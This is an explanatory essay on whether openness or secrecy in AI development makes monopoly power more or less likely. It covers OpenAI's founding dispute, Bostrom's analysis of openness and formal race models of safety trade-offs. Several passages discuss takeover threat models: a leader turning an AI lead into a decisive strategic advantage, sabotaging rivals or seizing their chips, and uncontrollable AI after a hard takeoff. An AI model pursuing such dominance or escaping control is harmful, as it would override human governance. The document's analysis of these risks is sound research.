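# How openness or secrecy in AI development affects who gains monopoly power

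## What openness, secrecy and monopoly power mean in AI development

Openness in AI development means making parts of it, such as methods and models, available to outsiders, and secrecy means deliberately withholding one or more of those parts. A developer's choice between them affects who else can build comparable systems, and so whether any one actor gains monopoly power, which is the ability to exclude others from AI's benefits or to dictate the terms on which they get them.

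Most current AI systems are neural networks, large webs of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer starts with arbitrary weights, runs the network on a great deal of data, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights repeatedly so that the outputs improve. This process, called training, takes large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data so that it behaves differently. A model is therefore much more expensive to train than to copy, and most disputes about openness start from this difference.

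### The dispute over OpenAI's founding

On 11 December 2015 a group that included the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a non-profit research laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. It saw Google, which owned the London laboratory DeepMind, as its rival. Altman had written to Musk that May that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. By February 2016 Musk was complaining of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of founders' letters made public through a later lawsuit.

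Musk gave the public version of the argument to the journalist Steven Levy, saying that the best defence against misuse of AI was to empower as many people as possible. If everyone has AI powers, he said, no single person or small group can have "AI superpower". Levy asked about a villain like Dr. Evil using what OpenAI had published. Altman replied that most humans are good and keep the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would do the same. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else was the worse danger.

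This argument assumes that what OpenAI published would be enough for other people to build or run comparable AI. It also assumes that the resulting AIs would restrain one another, and that a world in which dangerous people also have the technology is better than one in which a single party has it alone.

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the last two premises in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Instead of Dr. Evil, he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing to finish first. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join him. If he then publishes his team's work, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on while Dr. Good is still testing. In Alexander's account, openness lets the most careless person in the world decide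 how soon the AI is switched on.

Alexander accepted the founders' argument for one scenario, in which AI improves slowly and stays easy to control. Many people would then own roughly equal systems, and the main worry would be who controls them. In a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from crude to far beyond human ability in a matter of weeks, he thought distribution wouldn't matter, because there would be too little time for it to make a difference and nobody really "has" an AI that nobody can control.

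Alexander also thought the founders overrated the danger of monopoly. He expected a government to break up or regulate any company that grew too strong, and he considered even a world run by Google a minor problem compared with human extinction. His argument is weaker for states than for firms, because a government that can restrain Google would not necessarily restrain itself. Government intervention also depends on officials noticing the threat in time, as he partly conceded.

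One of those who answered him, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), wanted openness for a different reason than Musk. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, he wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. Hibbard valued openness because it lets the public know what AI is for and how it works. Such scrutiny might restrain a powerful developer even if no outsider could match its systems.

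Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and asked for his counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that publishes court documents, published the exchange. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was right for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

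Three weeks after the launch, the founders were already using "open" to mean either sharing the means of making AI or sharing what AI produces. Greg Brockman, another founder, drew the same distinction in March 2016 in an answer he drafted for a magazine, which said that OpenAI would give away its research for now and the benefits of its research always. The distinction matters for monopoly power because a laboratory that shares only the benefits still decides who receives them and on what terms. Under Altman's first sketch of the organisation, from June 2015, five people would govern it and would decide how to use the technology where the good of the world did not settle the question.

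OpenAI's founding statement exists in two versions. On OpenAI's site, the aim is for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The copy that the non-profit Future of Life Institute posted, Brockman and Sutskever's *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), has "as is possible safely", which leaves room to withhold things for safety reasons.

OpenAI's practice followed Sutskever's email. In its Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and offered GPT-3 only as a paid service in 2020 (DT Next, *OPENAI case*). When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, compute, data and training method. The technical report, quoted on downes.ca, cites both competition and safety as reasons, but outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.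 Sutskever said "Flat out, we were wrong" about the earlier policy in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023).

Money also played a part. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at virtually every intellectual task, would take billions of dollars a year in compute. That was more than anyone thought a non-profit could raise, so the founders began to plan a for-profit company. OpenAI published this account while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it is not a neutral source. If the cost estimate was right, though, it undermines the premise Alexander did not challenge, that publishing research gives everyone AI powers, because using that research to build the best systems costs billions.

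Musk claimed in the suit that Altman and Brockman had exploited his support for a charity to get rich. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### What a developer can open

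Much of the 2015 exchange treated AI development as either open or closed. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna asked instead which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. Six of these dimensions are relevant to monopoly power.

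A developer that publishes a model's weights lets outsiders run the model without asking permission, though they may not know how to build the next one. Code is the software that trains or runs the model, and a developer may publish the code for running it without the code for training it. Methods are the algorithms, training recipes and insights that turn compute and data into capability. They are hard to keep secret because they spread through papers, lectures and employees who change jobs. Data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. Developers often withhold it for legal or commercial reasons even when they release the weights.

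Openness about capabilities means telling outsiders what a system can do, including systems still in the laboratory. Openness about plans means disclosing a developer's goals, timetable and intended uses of the technology. Both give rivals little help with the engineering, but they help governments and the public notice when a developer is pulling ahead. Hibbard wanted this kind of openness.

Developers can be open about one part of an AI system and secretive about another. DeepMind published the method behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but never released its weights. Volunteers used the paper to rebuild a chess version. Competitors can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights by training their own model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

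For a single model, access runs roughly along this range:

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-house only | At most, the developer's own description of the model | AlphaZero (Google DeepMind) |
| Selective access | Use of the model for chosen customers, agencies or testers | The weights of AlphaFold 3, a model of molecular structures, which Google DeepMind gives to academic researchers on application |
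| Public service | Use through a website or a programming interface, free or paid, while the weights stay with the developer | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | A file that anyone can download, run and modify, usually without the training data or the full recipe | R1 (DeepSeek, a Chinese company) |
| Fully open source | Weights, code and training data, under a licence that permits reuse | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit) |

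Models at the first three levels are closed, and the others are open-weight. People often call all open-weight models "open source", a habit that *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises. In ordinary software, open source means anyone can inspect, change and redistribute the whole program. A user who has only a model's weights can adapt the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. An open-weight release therefore spreads the ability to use AI more widely than the ability to make it.

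Özcan and colleagues conclude that technical access to a model's weights matters more than the legal terms of its licence. Meta, which has since changed its policy on releasing models, prohibited military use in the licence of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

They also stress that nobody can recall weights after release. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise the price, change the terms or cut a customer off at any time. The publisher of an open-weight model permanently gives up most of that power over the version it released, but it can keep the next version closed. How much power it then retains depends partly on the open-closed lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models on a given measure. If the lag is only a few weeks, a closed developer has little to withhold.

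### Market power, decisive strategic advantage and singletons

"Monopoly" can refer to outcomes of very different scale. In commerce, it means market power, which is a firm's ability to hold prices above the competitive level or shut out rivals. At the larger end is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all others politically or militarily.

Windows gave Microsoft enough market power to overcharge its customers, but not a decisive advantage that would have let it overrule a state. Alexander used this example to argue against OpenAI's founders. Almost every use of a computer required Windows, and people feared that Microsoft would take over the internet. Instead, Apple and Google outcompeted it, free alternatives such as Linux were available throughout, and the US government kept threatening to break it up.

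But the example addresses only part of what the founders had said. Altman told Levy that he did not want AI usable only by Google, which is a worry about market power. In the same interview he warned of an entity "a million times more powerful than any human", a danger that no antitrust case deals with. The holder of a decisive advantage may also choose not to use it. Alexander gives the example of the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons and, as he puts it, mostly failed to press its advantage.

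Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton doesn't require capture by a small group, since the agency could be a world government answerable to every adult on earth as well as a dictator who conquered the world. H. G. Wells imagined a benign singleton in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs prove so destructive that humanity unites under a single government to prevent their use. A person can therefore want openness because it makes capture by a small group less likely and still regret that it also makes a singleton less likely.

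### Who might hold monopoly power

Three kinds of actor could gain monopoly power. Established states have armies, tax revenue and the power to make law. Large firms have capital and customers. Many also own complementary assets, which gain value when a model is free, such as chips, cloud services, data or a user base. These two groups make up most of the status quo powers, those who already hold wealth and political power. Challengers, such as start-ups, small laboratories and weaker states, start with little market share, wealth or state power.

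An actor can be of two kinds at once. A Chinese start-up with government backing is a challenger in the market, but it may draw on the money and protection of an established state, and its success may add to that state's power. Actors can also change kind. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". By the time of the verdict in May 2026, the company had a valuation of $852 billion. A claim that openness favours challengers has to specify when, because a successful challenger becomes a status quo power and may then try to keep later challengers out.

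Referring only to a firm or a state can also obscure the few people who direct it. According to OpenAI, Musk asked in 2017 for majority equity, initial control of the board and the role of chief executive, and the others refused because they did not want any individual to have absolute control.

Musk's sentence about AI powers runs together two questions. One is how likely it is that any actor gains monopoly power. The other is who that actor would be, if there is one: an established state, a large firm or a challenger. The chance of a monopoly by a state, for instance, is a product:

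P(state monopoly) = P(any monopoly) × P(the holder is a state, given a monopoly)

Openness can make a monopoly less likely while making it more likely that a state holds any monopoly that does arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under secrecy the chance of any monopoly is 40 per cent, and that a state would hold it in 30 per cent of those cases. The chance of a state monopoly is then 12 per cent. Suppose that openness halves the chance of any monopoly to 20 per cent but leaves the resources that states command as the only remaining advantage, so that a state would hold the monopoly in 80 per cent of cases. The chance of a state monopoly rises to 16 per cent, while the chance of a monopoly by anyone else falls from 28 per cent to 4 per cent. On these numbers, someone who fears monopoly as such would choose openness, while someone who agrees on all the facts but fears governments far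 more than companies or laboratories might choose secrecy.

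## Whether sharing AI research makes a monopoly less likely

The invented numbers above assumed that openness halves the chance of a monopoly. Bostrom gives a reason to expect openness to lower that chance, though he puts no figure on it. By openness he mostly means releasing all relevant source code and publishing algorithms and insights as promptly as is practicable. His argument has three steps:

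1. Developers differ in what they know how to build. If they all have the same algorithms, or even the same code, the main things left to separate them are compute and data.
2. With less to separate them, developers progress at more similar rates, and more of them can run systems close to the best.
3. A developer with several rivals close behind is less likely to become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

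Sharing research matters little where developers differ more in compute than in knowledge. It also takes time to have an effect. Bostrom points out that copying an idea takes effort, so its originator can remain the only user for a while after publishing it. Firms do original research partly to build the skill they need to use other people's research, so a published method is likely to help laboratories already near the front more than newcomers.

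### A leader that keeps its own methods secret

Bostrom's argument works best when everyone shares, but a leader can read what others publish and publish nothing. Suppose nine of ten laboratories each find one useful idea a year, and the tenth, the leader, finds two. The ideas are all different, equally valuable and immediately usable, and any laboratory with 22 of them can build a decisive system.

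| Who shares | Leader's ideas after a year | Ideas of each other laboratory after a year | Leader reaches 22 ideas in | Others reach 22 ideas in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1 | 11 years | 22 years |
| Everyone | 11 | 11 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Everyone except the leader | 11 | 9 | 2 years | about 2 years 5 months |
| Only the leader | 2 | 3 | 11 years | 7 years 4 months |

If only the leader keeps secrets, it is two ideas ahead after a year, compared with one if nobody shares. But its lead in time shrinks from 11 years to about five months, because the other nine also learn from one another. The lead in time probably matters more for a monopoly, since it determines how long the leader has the system to itself. However, the leader now builds the system in two years instead of 11, so governments have much less time to respond.

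This result depends heavily on the nine laboratories finding different things. If they all find the same idea each year, and the leader finds two others, the nine learn nothing from sharing with each other. The leader learns their idea and so has three new ideas a year, while each of them has one. Their openness then widens the lead on both measures.

In the example, the leader has good reason to keep its research secret. If it alone published, each of the other nine laboratories would have three ideas a year while the leader had only two, and they would overtake it. The smaller laboratories have a similar reason to stop publishing. If one of them stopped while everyone else continued, it would have 11 ideas a year and the others would have ten. General openness is therefore unstable unless something rewards the laboratories that take part.

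One such reward, which Bostrom mentions, is that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. That may not be enough, because even if secrecy drove away so many good researchers that the leader's output halved, it would still have ten ideas to the others' nine. Leaks would narrow the gap about as much. If one of the leader's two ideas got out each year, the others would have ten ideas to the leader's eleven.

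A developer can also publish for years and then stop. Bostrom sees some merit in this, because whatever a laboratory publishes long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. Early openness therefore has benefits and may not make the race closer at the end. But he also notes that this approach removes one of the main reasons for wanting openness, since a developer that can stop sharing at the critical moment has not really committed itself to sharing. Sutskever recommended this approach in 2016, when he advised that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

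### Whether a small lead is enough

A five-month lead is short in most industries, but it could be enough to gain a monopoly in AI if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The leader would then pull ahead fastest just before the end of the race.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how AI progress accelerates as AI speeds up research. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and by the top of the scale better AI has made research ten times as fast for the same compute. A leader going at full speed covers the scale in 18 months, spending about 15 on the first half and three on the second.

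Gan's equations imply that when the leader reaches the end of the scale, a rival on the same path has covered only about 29 per cent of it if six months behind, and about 75 per cent if one month behind. Gan took his main targets from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls his calibration illustrative. The scale is also a modelling choice, so 75 per cent of it doesn't translate directly into economic or military strength.

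In Gan's model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly through the diffusion of methods, which closes about 11 per cent of its gap to the leader each month. Sharing methods would raise that percentage and secrecy would lower it. Near the end, the leader gains about 0.35 on the scale every month, while diffusion across a gap of 0.5 gives the follower only about 0.05. The gap therefore keeps growing in the final months unless methods spread several times faster than Gan assumes. Diffusion alone also can't take the follower past the leader, because once they are level the follower has nothing left to copy.

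A rival one month behind will reach the leader's current level a month later unless the leader stops it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key issue whether the winner of a race could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. If the leader could sabotage rival projects or seize their chips within that month, nine laboratories close behind would not prevent a monopoly. If it takes years to turn better AI into factories, weapons or political control, the rivals catch up first and Bostrom's third step holds. This is close to Alexander's distinction between slow progress and a hard takeoff, except that in Gan's scenario sharing can fail to prevent a monopoly even though progress takes 18 months.

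### What a close race costs

Bostrom thinks a close race makes monopoly less likely but advanced AI more dangerous. Suppose a developer has a fully working AI but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. A developer with a large lead can take that time, but one with rivals close behind may lose its lead to someone less careful if it waits. Some safety measures might also make an AI worse at its job. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without being overtaken.

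The number of rivals matters, as well as how close they are. Bostrom expects that if many developers have nearly the best systems, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. He also expects agreement to be harder to reach among more developers. Competition may also shift spending toward speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, shows in a formal model that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed.

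Gan's work suggests that a leader's ability to pause depends on the follower's compute as well as the length of the lead. In his calibration, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader pauses, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and takes 12 months to catch up, so the leader could do Bostrom's six months of safety work and still be ahead. But if the follower is six months behind with as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, before the safety work is finished. A leader can therefore pause for longer when its rival keeps up by copying than when an equally close rival can do its own research. By the same reasoning, sharing methods with a developer that has little compute reduces the leader's ability to pause less than sharing them with one that has a lot.

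OpenAI's founders hoped that many AIs would keep each other in check, which would offset some of this danger. Bostrom is sceptical because the AIs may all have the same flaw if they are copies or slight modifications of one design. Openness makes that more likely because laboratories can use the same code. He also argues that a balance of power among AIs would not guarantee a good outcome for people. He compares people in that situation to the other hominid species, which did not benefit from having many humans compete with each other.

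His other worry is that openness makes a singleton less likely. Some technology might make attack much cheaper than defence. His example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer, can wreck the natural environment, and is prohibitively expensive to protect against. He expects that in a world with many independent powers, someone would eventually release it by accident, in war or as blackmail. A singleton could prevent that. It could also stop owners of digital minds from multiplying them until each one works as hard as possible and earns barely enough to cover its electricity and hardware. Independent owners would have strong incentives to do this, and any country that banned it might lose the business to another.

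These are reasons to want global coordination, but a singleton is only one way to get it. Gan points out that nearly every country took part in the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, and that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit strategic arms. He also notes that cooperation is easier with few players, which supports Bostrom's view that powerful developers would coordinate more easily if there were fewer of them.

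Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on whom one is trying to help. Bostrom concludes that the political effects of a closer race are probably bad from the standpoint of someone who mainly wants to minimise existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). He finds a close race easier to defend from the standpoint of someone who puts people alive today first. A future civilisation could have enormous resources, and getting some share of them rather than none might matter much more to a person than the size of the share. Such a person might accept more danger for a better chance of getting a share.

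### Telling rivals how far ahead you are

The points above concern openness about methods. Openness about capabilities doesn't directly narrow the gap between the leading project and its rivals, though it may change how hard rivals race and how many risks they take. Bostrom adds that such openness could make it easier for a government to nationalise the leading project.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

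In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0. If another team succeeds, the outcome is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is enmity. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who wins. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. They looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, in three cases: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's.

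Suppose everyone's capability is known and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to cut its safety to just under s − Δ to win, and s − Δ is then roughly what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e

so this is the most safety the leader can afford before the second team finds it worthwhile to compete. If Δ is greater than e, the leader can be completely safe. On average the gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so adding teams brings the front-runners closer together and makes the leader less careful.

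The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, which means that the best possible team outranks the worst by twice as much as anyone can gain by dropping all precautions:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger here because teams can see when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. Once everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team takes risks if another is close behind. However, when enmity and μ are both low, full information can be safer than private information. Extra teams also don't always add danger. If teams know only their own capability and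 μ is high, having more of them makes the winner more likely to be strong and therefore careful.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model the sharing of methods, but one way to represent it is to halve μ, which brings the teams' capabilities closer together. With two teams, the chance of disaster then rises from 0 to 50 per cent when neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and to 67 per cent in the other two cases. This supports Bostrom's worry about close races. By contrast, a credible promise to share the benefits would lower enmity, which always reduces the danger in this model.

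But the model cannot show whether openness prevents a monopoly, because exactly one team wins every race. The most capable team also wins in all three cases, so information doesn't affect who wins, though it does change how much safety the winner gives up.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed that by adding luck. They have two states, and the one with the better score (they call it performance) is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

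P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance levels, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

When the model includes luck, public information about capabilities can be safer than private information, even between bitter rivals. When decisiveness (m) is low, cutting corners on safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, and a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to do it. When m is high, two states that learn they are close will both give up a lot of safety. In the main numerical example, public information stops being safer when m reaches about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low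 early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and high in the final stages. That would favour openness about capabilities early and secrecy about them late, much like Bostrom's suggestion about methods.

The winner also becomes harder to predict, because a leader with a modest advantage could easily lose an indecisive race. There is still only one winner, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that risk rises if the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Sharing methods could raise risk in this way, since it lets more of the losers build and test dangerous systems.

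Their historical examples are less convincing than the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories made missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it learned it was ahead.

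It is also doubtful that a developer will become more cautious when it knows it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard holds back unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as showing that a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A large lead may therefore give the leader room to be careful while making its rivals more reckless.

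In all these race models except Stafford's, developers choose their safety levels once. Real developers can watch each other and react, which gives disclosure another use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the best AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race. A leader may then pause even while its rival keeps going, because the leader's own profits are at stake. So firms in a close race may still pause if they fear the disaster enough and it would hit them too.

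Secrecy about capabilities makes such restraint harder to maintain. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for six months, and safety research advances at half a firm's top speed. If the firm secretly races while its rival advances only as fast as safety research, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their unreleased systems. A leading firm could do this while keeping its methods secret. Its rivals would then have more reason to trust a pause, but the leader would also keep its lead and its chance of a monopoly.

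## Whether shared methods favour the owners of computing power or small groups

Bostrom argues that openness could affect who gains a monopoly, if anyone does, and that the effect depends on what developers most lack. He expects shared methods to strengthen established powers if the main shortage is computing power, but they may help a small group with little money or power if what's missing is one final idea. In 2017 he thought it unclear what the main shortage would be, so he called the overall effect ambiguous.

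### If compute is the bottleneck

A developer can get ahead by having more compute or better methods. Compute costs money, so those who are already rich can buy the most. It is also spread across many owners and countries, and governments can control it to some extent. Breakthroughs in methods are less predictable, and a single laboratory may be the only one to have a particular breakthrough. Bostrom therefore thinks a company or small group is more likely to find a crucial algorithm than to acquire most of the world's compute. If everyone publishes their methods, a small group loses its best chance of getting ahead, and influence over a world with advanced AI depends more on existing wealth and power.

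Some people would welcome this. Bostrom gives the example of someone who would rather see AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their present wealth and power, than by whichever laboratory happened to succeed.

Suppose a state, a firm and a challenger each have some compute and a secret method. Each actor's effective power is its compute multiplied by how much its method increases what that compute can do.

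| Actor | Compute | Method multiplier | Effective power if methods stay secret | Effective power if all use the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 50 | 1 | 50 (29%) | 600 (59%) |
| Firm | 30 | 2 | 60 (35%) | 360 (35%) |
| Challenger | 5 | 12 | 60 (35%) | 60 (6%) |

The challenger can do exactly as much as before, but its share falls from 35 to 6 per cent because the others now use its method on far more compute. The firm's share doesn't change. In general, sharing the best method changes an actor's share by this factor:

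share after sharing / share before = m̄ / m

Here m is the actor's own multiplier and m̄ is the average multiplier per unit of compute, which is 170/85 = 2 in the example. The state's share doubles because its multiplier is half the average, and the challenger's share falls to a sixth of its earlier size because its multiplier is six times the average.

Sharing therefore hurts whoever has unusually good methods, who may not be the challenger. If the state had the multiplier of 12 and the challenger had 1, the state would hold 90 per cent of effective power under secrecy and 59 per cent under sharing. A challenger without good methods of its own also gains from sharing. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes such a situation, arguing that rising costs already favour those with compute, data and money, and that restricted access to closed models makes this worse.

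Bostrom's claim is about the average outcome expected before anyone knows who will make the breakthrough. Suppose each of the three actors is equally likely to discover the method that multiplies compute by 12. If the discoverer keeps it secret, the other two have a multiplier of 1, and the average shares are 47 per cent for the state, 38 for the firm and 15 for the challenger. If the discoverer shares it, the shares are 59, 35 and 6. Openness still raises the state's share, though by less than in the table.

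In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to direct AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk that rivals could immediately copy almost any published advance, while algorithms were "inert" without scale. He thought that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, its open research might be helping Google "for free". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Karpathy had an interest in this conclusion, because he went on to suggest that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla.

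*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models what happens when methods and chips improve for everyone. In the model, an AI's performance depends on how much its developer spends on compute and how efficiently that spending turns into performance. Greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because reaching it costs less, and also gives every developer more performance for the same money.

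The model has three kinds of actor: large investors in compute, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics. After one improvement in efficiency, only the large investors can train a model with some new capability. After another, the companies can too, and later so can individuals. By then the large investors have moved on to better models. Pilz and colleagues note that a large investor may have a complete monopoly on a new capability until others reach it. In their model, equal access to methods spreads each capability widely, but the biggest spenders stay ahead.

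### What a larger share of compute is worth

A developer's share of influence can differ from its share of effective power. In some markets a small lead is worth a great deal. Pilz and colleagues cite algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster system can take the whole profit, and law, where the aim is to beat the other side's argument. If influence in the example grew with the square of effective power, the challenger's share of influence would drop from 37 per cent to less than 1 per cent when everyone used the best method. If influence grew with the square root, so that extra power helped less and less, the share would drop only from 34 to 15 per cent.

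For some tasks, extra performance eventually stops mattering. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer now gains little from doing it better. Suppose power above 300 adds no benefit. With the best method in the example, the state and the firm have already reached that limit and the challenger is at 60. If someone publishes a method five times better, the challenger also reaches 300 and all three are level. Openness about methods would then help the actor with the least compute. But Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders may keep their customers even after losing their technical lead, for instance by building AI into products people already use.

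The example also holds each actor's compute fixed, but a challenger with a secret method may be able to raise money to buy more. A unit of compute yields 12 units of effective power for the challenger and 1 for the state, so an investor who believes in the method has a good reason to fund the challenger. If the challenger triples its compute to 15 while the others stay the same, its effective power rises to 180 and its share to 62 per cent. With shared methods, the same compute would give it 16 per cent. It would also find the money harder to raise, because a unit of compute would be equally productive for every actor.

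OpenAI partly followed this route. In December 2018 Musk gave it a 0 per cent chance of being relevant next to Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. Three months later OpenAI announced a company that could take outside investment, and expected to raise many billions of dollars, largely for cloud computing. Investors were backing its staff and past results as well as any secret methods, so the case shows only that the distribution of computing power can change.

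Revenue can favour the owners of computing power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to increase their spending faster than anyone else, which would widen their lead even if everyone had the same methods.

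Compute could be shared as well as methods. *Democratising AI* (2023) suggests that developers could offer cloud services, or grants of time on a computer cluster, to groups with few resources. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, supports open research but thinks the best AI work has outgrown any single university. He wants a research commons that gives people from many institutions the resources to work at the frontier. If such a commons gave the challenger 25 more units of compute, the challenger would match the firm's effective power, and its share would be 27 per cent instead of 6. The commons would take far more money than publishing a paper, and whoever paid for it could decide who used it.

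### If a final idea is the bottleneck

Bostrom also makes the opposite argument, that openness can favour small groups. He considers a "hardware overhang", in which there is already more than enough computing power to run an advanced AI but nobody knows how to build one. If developers share nothing, each has to make every necessary discovery itself. A large group then has an advantage out of proportion to its size, because it is much more likely to make them all. If developers share their ideas, a group only has to make the last discovery, and its chance of doing so is roughly proportional to its size.

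Large corporations and national projects are more likely to answer to existing powers than someone working in a garage is. If openness favours small groups, it therefore reduces those powers' influence and makes it more likely that a small group gains control of the future.

Bostrom illustrates the advantage of large groups with a model that he calls "too simple to be realistic". Building an AI takes k key ideas. Each researcher finds any given one of them at an average rate of r per year, whatever anyone else is doing. The chance that a lone researcher still lacks a particular idea after y years is e^(−ry), so the chance of having it is

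p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and the chance of having all k ideas is p^k. A group of n researchers who tell each other everything finds each idea at a rate of rn. Its chance of having a particular idea is

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

and its chance of having them all is q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

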